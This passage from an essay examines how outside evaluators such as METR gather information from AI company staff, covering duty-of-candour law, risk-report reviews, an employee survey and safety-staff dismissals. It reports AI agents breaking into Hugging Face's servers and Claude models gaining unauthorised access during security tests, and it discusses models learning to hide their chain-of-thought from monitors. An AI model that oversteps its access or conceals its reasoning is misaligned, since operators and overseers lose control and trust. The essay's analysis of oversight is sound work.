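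But the Commission may have to rely on those written answers, because the AI Act gives the AI Office no express power to interview a model developer's staff. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms, lets the Commission interview anyone who consents.

### A duty to volunteer the truth

A ban on misleading statements doesn't require anyone to volunteer information an investigator hasn't asked for. Britain's Public Office (Accountability) Bill would go further for public bodies. It is known as the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 football stadium disaster in which 97 people died. Police later altered officers' statements to remove criticism of the force, and families spent decades trying to establish what had happened.

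The bill would impose a duty of candour on public authorities and officials. They would have to tell an inquiry if they might have relevant information, hand it over without waiting to be asked for it, and correct mistakes. Deliberate or reckless failures would carry criminal penalties. The government introduced the bill in September 2025. It was still in the House of Commons in January 2026, when the government postponed the next debate over a dispute about how the duty should apply to the intelligence services.

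If Ines owed such a duty, she couldn't describe 5 March accurately but leave out the run two days earlier. But the bill applies mainly to the state. It would cover the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and could cover some private organisations with public responsibilities. It wouldn't normally cover an AI developer that only sells its products to the public.

Extending the duty to AI developers would be reasonable if it fell on the company. A company can search its records, ask its engineers and hire lawyers to check the answer. An engineer with the same duty would have to guess what an investigator might find relevant, incriminate herself if necessary, and rely on protections that don't yet cover everyone she might talk to.

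### Federal attempts to override the states

AI company staff in the United States currently get most of their AI-specific protection from California law, which the federal government may weaken. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but Congress can override them.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it combined whistleblower protections with a three-year override of state laws on AI development. Mollenkamp reported in CQ Roll Call that the override had already brought Trahan significant criticism. The contents page of Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) includes a section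 on retaliation against AI whistleblowers, so employees would have gained something in exchange for the override.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as a single national standard to replace a patchwork of laws. Trahan's July summary lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws the bill would override, but it has no section on whistleblowers. The bill is not final. Targeted News Service carried Trahan's 19 November announcement of a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow.

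As summarised in July, the override covers state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. It doesn't mention employment, so SB 53's ban on retaliation might survive. But half of that ban protects employees who report breaches of SB 53's other rules, which Congress would displace. Ines could still report a catastrophic danger, but she might lose protection for the simpler report that her company promised to run a test and didn't, unless Congress also protected employees who report breaches of the new federal rules.

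## What can outside evaluators learn from AI company staff?

An outside evaluator can't compel Ines to say anything, and the law does little to protect her if she talks. Evaluators have still learned a good deal from AI company staff since 2025, mostly by requesting documents and written answers and then asking about inconsistencies. The best-documented examples come from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

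### Reviewing Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It blacks out some passages to protect trade secrets or public safety. METR reads the full versions, questions Anthropic about them and publishes its own opinion.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how this worked the first time. In August 2025 Anthropic gave METR a draft report on the risk that two Claude models would act on their own in ways that helped cause a catastrophe. METR sent back an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions for Anthropic to confirm or reject with a brief explanation. One was that Anthropic had done nothing to quietly weaken the abilities under assessment. Another was that Anthropic had no other information about the model that researchers would consider essential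 for judging its dangerous abilities.

That second item makes it harder to mislead METR by omission. If an evaluator never asks about earlier test runs and Ines doesn't mention them, she may only be withholding a fact. But if her company has confirmed in writing that it has shared everything essential, that confirmation is false. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, which would give anyone who knew an answer was misleading a chance to object.

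A follow-up question from METR led Anthropic to reconsider one of its answers. Models like Claude write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to hide that reasoning. Anthropic first indicated that it had put a negligible amount of such pressure on the models' reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR doesn't explain the first answer, but an internal miscommunication seems the most likely cause, since Anthropic found the contrary evidence itself and told METR about it.

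Something similar happened a year later. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August came across a set that the company's own search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. In both cases an outsider's request led Anthropic to discover its error without an interviewer having to catch anyone lying.

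Interviews played a much smaller part in the 2025 review. METR wanted to compare the checklist answers with the accounts of employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact the volunteers and other employees privately. The design was good, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published, and that person's account didn't differ substantially from the company's.

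One interview is unlikely to reveal a secret that few people know. Suppose eight of a company's 400 technical employees know about a shortened safety test. An evaluator who interviews one employee at random has a 2% chance of picking one of the eight. Fifteen interviews raise the chance to about 27%, and an employee who knows about the test might not mention it. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices wouldn't withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

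METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of failures to follow its safety policy in this area. That answer is useful, but a company whose employees were afraid to report would give the same one.

METR's access has varied a lot since then:

| Review | What METR received | Staff interviews | Anthropic's control over publication |
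|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Full report, checklist answers, written and spoken replies | One structured interview | Reviewed the text, changed nothing |
| March 2026, sabotage | Full report, replies to more than two dozen questions | None mentioned | Could veto or redact; METR reworded one point |
| April 2026, automated research | Staff survey questions and other internal evidence | None mentioned | Could veto or redact; did neither |
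| October 2026, misalignment | Internal risk report only | None | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| November 2026, pace of AI research | Internal data and eleven weeks at the company | About fifteen | Could redact; removed most of the key evidence |

Written questions can bring out facts that embarrass a company. METR reports in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) that it learned from private correspondence that one of Anthropic's experiments had methodological problems, which probably made the model look more capable of secret sabotage than it was. METR became slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in the other experiments. Anthropic also told METR that an automated check of its training tasks had failed to run on 4% of them. An employee who wanted only to make the company look good would have left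 both facts out.

Evaluators can learn from full documents even without talking to staff. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the company's internal version of the report. They agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

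Interviews became more important once METR had people inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. During that time, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working there. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice its earlier rate, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions,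 but readers can't check most of the reasoning behind them.

The internal documents also gave METR a better idea of how sure Anthropic was. In August, the company had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was accurate, and nothing suggests that it meant to mislead, but someone who read only that statement was unlikely to guess how close to two the figure was.

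### The survey of sixteen employees

In February 2026 Anthropic used its own staff's opinions as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was safe. It needed to judge whether the model could automate AI research, which might speed up AI development dangerously. Most existing tests were too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the survey in detail.

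The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Eleven employees chose the lowest answer available, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Three said replacement was likely, and two said it was already possible.

Anthropic then sent direct messages to the five who hadn't chosen the lowest answer. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In its risk report, Anthropic stated that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering something different, and it had counted the missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic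 to correct this in a revised report.

METR mainly criticized the answer options for being too coarse. If all 16 employees had believed there was a 40% chance that the model could soon replace a researcher, all 16 would have chosen the lowest option, and Anthropic would still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write any percentage.

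METR also thought the wording might have encouraged low answers. Employees read at the top that the survey was one of the company's main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the next safety level, which requires stricter precautions. The key question appeared in a table of abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also considered 16 people a small sample, and its own experiments with software developers had made it doubt that survey respondents can accurately judge AI's effect on their work.

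The follow-up is the part that most resembles an interview. It is reasonable to go back to people whose answers are surprising, since they may have misread the question, but Anthropic went back only to those whose answers implied more danger. Suppose two employees had misread the question and overstated the danger, and two others had misread it and understated the danger. The follow-up would have corrected only the first two, so the final count would have understated the danger even if everyone was honest.

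Employees may also feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. In its March review, METR was very uncertain how much this had mattered. By April it had seen summaries of the follow-up messages, though not the messages themselves, and found no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Anthropic could have avoided both problems by asking all 16 people the same follow-up question, or by having METR ask it.

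METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence. It had tested the model itself, and during months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating research. Without that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. There is no sign that any of the 16 employees tried to mislead anyone. The survey was weak because of how Anthropic asked the questions and counted the answers, and an outsider could discover this only because Anthropic shared the questions.

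### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a security test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI invited METR to investigate. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms:

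- The investigators would answer seven specific questions about what the agents did, how they worked together and how they reasoned.
- They would not examine earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat.
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, whereas the private report had contained over a hundred.
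- METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000.

These terms focused the investigation on the agents rather than the people who ran them. An investigator who can't examine a company's internal inquiry has little reason to question employees about who knew what, or when. The investigators worked mostly from records, including more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. They needed staff mainly to collect and explain these records.

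OpenAI deserves credit for its cooperation. It invited outsiders in while its own investigation was still under way, and staff answered questions during an unusually busy period. The investigators had planned a two-day visit, but when they raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, it invited them back. After their second report noted that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them again and gave them a fuller set. The third visit also let them correct their own mistake of taking an agent's name for the name of a project phase.

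It is harder to know what the published report leaves out. METR says in a footnote that it depends on good working relationships with companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. It also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR disclosed this voluntarily and stands by its substantive claims, but readers can't tell which sentences would have been harsher if it didn't need to work with OpenAI again.

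METR had made a similar admission earlier in the year about its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given it access to their best internal models and to non-public information, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR said it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

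An evaluator that takes no payment can therefore still have a conflict of interest. METR depends on AI companies for access much as Ines depends on her company for a job, so both have a reason to soften what they say. But METR doesn't always soften its criticism. When it criticized the staff survey, it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate even though Anthropic could veto the review.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

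About five weeks after METR published its investigation, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. The *Wall Street Journal* reported this on 1 October 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, describes their jobs and what each of them has said about the reason:

| Employee | Job | Their account of the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
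| Tomek Korbak | Worked on the Hugging Face investigation; METR's technical contact | OpenAI told him in person that it was because of how he communicated with METR |
| Mikita Balesni | Worked on the Hugging Face investigation | He put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests |
| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email |

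Wang says that the company itself gave her access to the email for recruiting, and that she asked its IT staff to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but they didn't. Korbak wrote, "Talking to METR was my job," and says he got no reason in writing.

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter denying that they had leaked concerns about a new OpenAI model to a news site or done anything improper in their dealings with METR. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that they wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

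OpenAI says its investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations. It called the matter a breach of trust and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not give the specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

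Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and accused them of mishandling information. They disagree about whether the accusation is true and whether it was the real reason for the dismissals. In Korbak's case, their accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Someone who answers an evaluator's questions every day has to keep deciding what he may share. OpenAI could sincerely regard one of those decisions as a breach of its policy even if Korbak sincerely thought he was doing his job. If so, OpenAI would have dismissed him over what he told METR, though not necessarily for raising safety concerns. Outsiders have only the two sides' statements, which don't establish that Korbak broke a rule or that OpenAI punished him for being candid.

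In their letter, the three say that what OpenAI has said about their dismissals is making current employees "afraid to speak". They are hardly neutral, and nobody has measured the effect, but it is plausible because employees react to what they believe about a dismissal, true or not. In the earlier example, each extra percentage point in the chance of dismissal costs Ines about $10,000 in unvested shares. If she thinks a colleague lost his job for saying too much to an evaluator, and nobody will tell her what he said, her safest course is to say very little. OpenAI could reduce this fear without discussing anyone's personnel file by publishing the rules on what staff may tell an evaluator.

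The three also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or limiting evaluators' access. OpenAI hasn't ended the work, and on 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, for a first phase of assessments inside the company. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Nobody outside the company knows whether its staff now speak less freely to METR.

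### Who chooses the interviewees?

Several proposals would give outsiders more opportunities to question AI company staff. How much they could learn depends largely on who chooses which employees they talk to and who can send the outsiders away.

| Proposal | Who chooses the interviewees? | Who can end the access? |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous interviews in a compliance review | The reviewer if the contract allows it, otherwise the company | The company |
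| Audits of AI developers | The same, unless a law gives the auditor the choice | The company, unless a law requires audits |
| Evaluators placed inside the company | Largely the evaluators, among people willing to talk | The company |
| White House accord | Whoever each company's agreement names | The company |
| Interviews under a treaty | The inspectors, if the treaty says so | The government, by obstructing them or leaving the treaty |

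#### Anonymous interviews

Homewood and colleagues proposed outside reviews of whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, and recognised that employees may censor themselves. A reviewer could interview people anonymously, so that the company sees the findings but not who said what. This works only if the company can't identify the sources. If a reviewer talks to two people on a team of ten and then reports a complaint, the company has a one in two chance of guessing who made it. Interviewing all ten lowers that chance to one in ten, and being seen at an interview then reveals nothing.

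The reviewer should choose whole teams to interview, because a company that supplies its own list of interviewees can leave out the team with the problem. A company unhappy with the findings can also hire a different reviewer next year. Asking for volunteers, as Anthropic did in 2025, is better than accepting a list from managers, but it may leave out the frightened people whom anonymity is supposed to help, particularly if colleagues can see who volunteers.

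#### Audits

Brundage and colleagues proposed in-depth audits of AI developers that combine interviews with access to models and company records. Records make it much easier to choose the right people to interview. In the earlier example, fifteen random interviews among 400 employees had only a 27% chance of including at least one of the eight who knew about the shortened test. If the records show which 30 people worked on that test, and the eight are among them, fifteen random interviews within that group will almost certainly include at least one of the eight.

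An auditor needs this freedom most when the company is reluctant to grant it. At present a contract sets the terms, and the company can let the contract end. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would require the largest developers to hire licensed evaluators. A company might still prefer evaluators known for asking few questions, unless somebody else appointed them.

#### Evaluators inside the company

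In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started. It says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require them to redact some sensitive information.

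This arrangement suits people like Ines better than a formal interview. An evaluator who works down the corridor for eleven weeks can notice that two test runs happened in one week and ask about them over coffee. Employees who talk to evaluators every day about ordinary work are also harder to identify as the source of a complaint than those who attend a single scheduled meeting. But evaluators who eat lunch with Paul may come to like him and then give him the benefit of the doubt for the same reasons Ines does.

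In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from assessing Anthropic. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has.

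The last objection is the strongest. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority, and a bank can't tell them to leave. Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight. METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published after METR staff had spent weeks inside the company, judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold. That counts against the claim that METR can't be a meaningful check. But METR also agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, so we can't infer from this what Anthropic would do if METR concluded that a release was dangerous.

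#### The White House accord

Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it says commits companies to working with outside auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that promise with an agreement that covers one narrow subject and gives the evaluator no say in whom to interview. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz considers that plausible, though he thinks the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. The accord may still make it more embarrassing for a company to have no outside evaluator, which would give evaluators somewhat more bargaining power.

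#### Interviews under a treaty

If countries signed a treaty to limit AI development, inspectors could interview engineers to check whether a secret project existed. They would have an advantage over METR because they wouldn't need the developer to invite them back. A government that refused them access would also be publicly breaching the treaty, whereas a company can let a contract lapse without anyone noticing.

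The inspections in Iraq suggest how a government could make a formal right to interviews less useful. UN inspectors were entitled to see scientists in private, and the government didn't have to forbid this, because many scientists asked for a witness themselves. An engineer in a country that punishes disloyalty would have the same reason to ask for one. Negotiators would need to settle in advance what happens when an engineer declines to talk alone. For example, inspectors could receive extra access to computing records at that engineer's workplace, so that refusals would have consequences for the government even if no one treated them as proof of a secret project.
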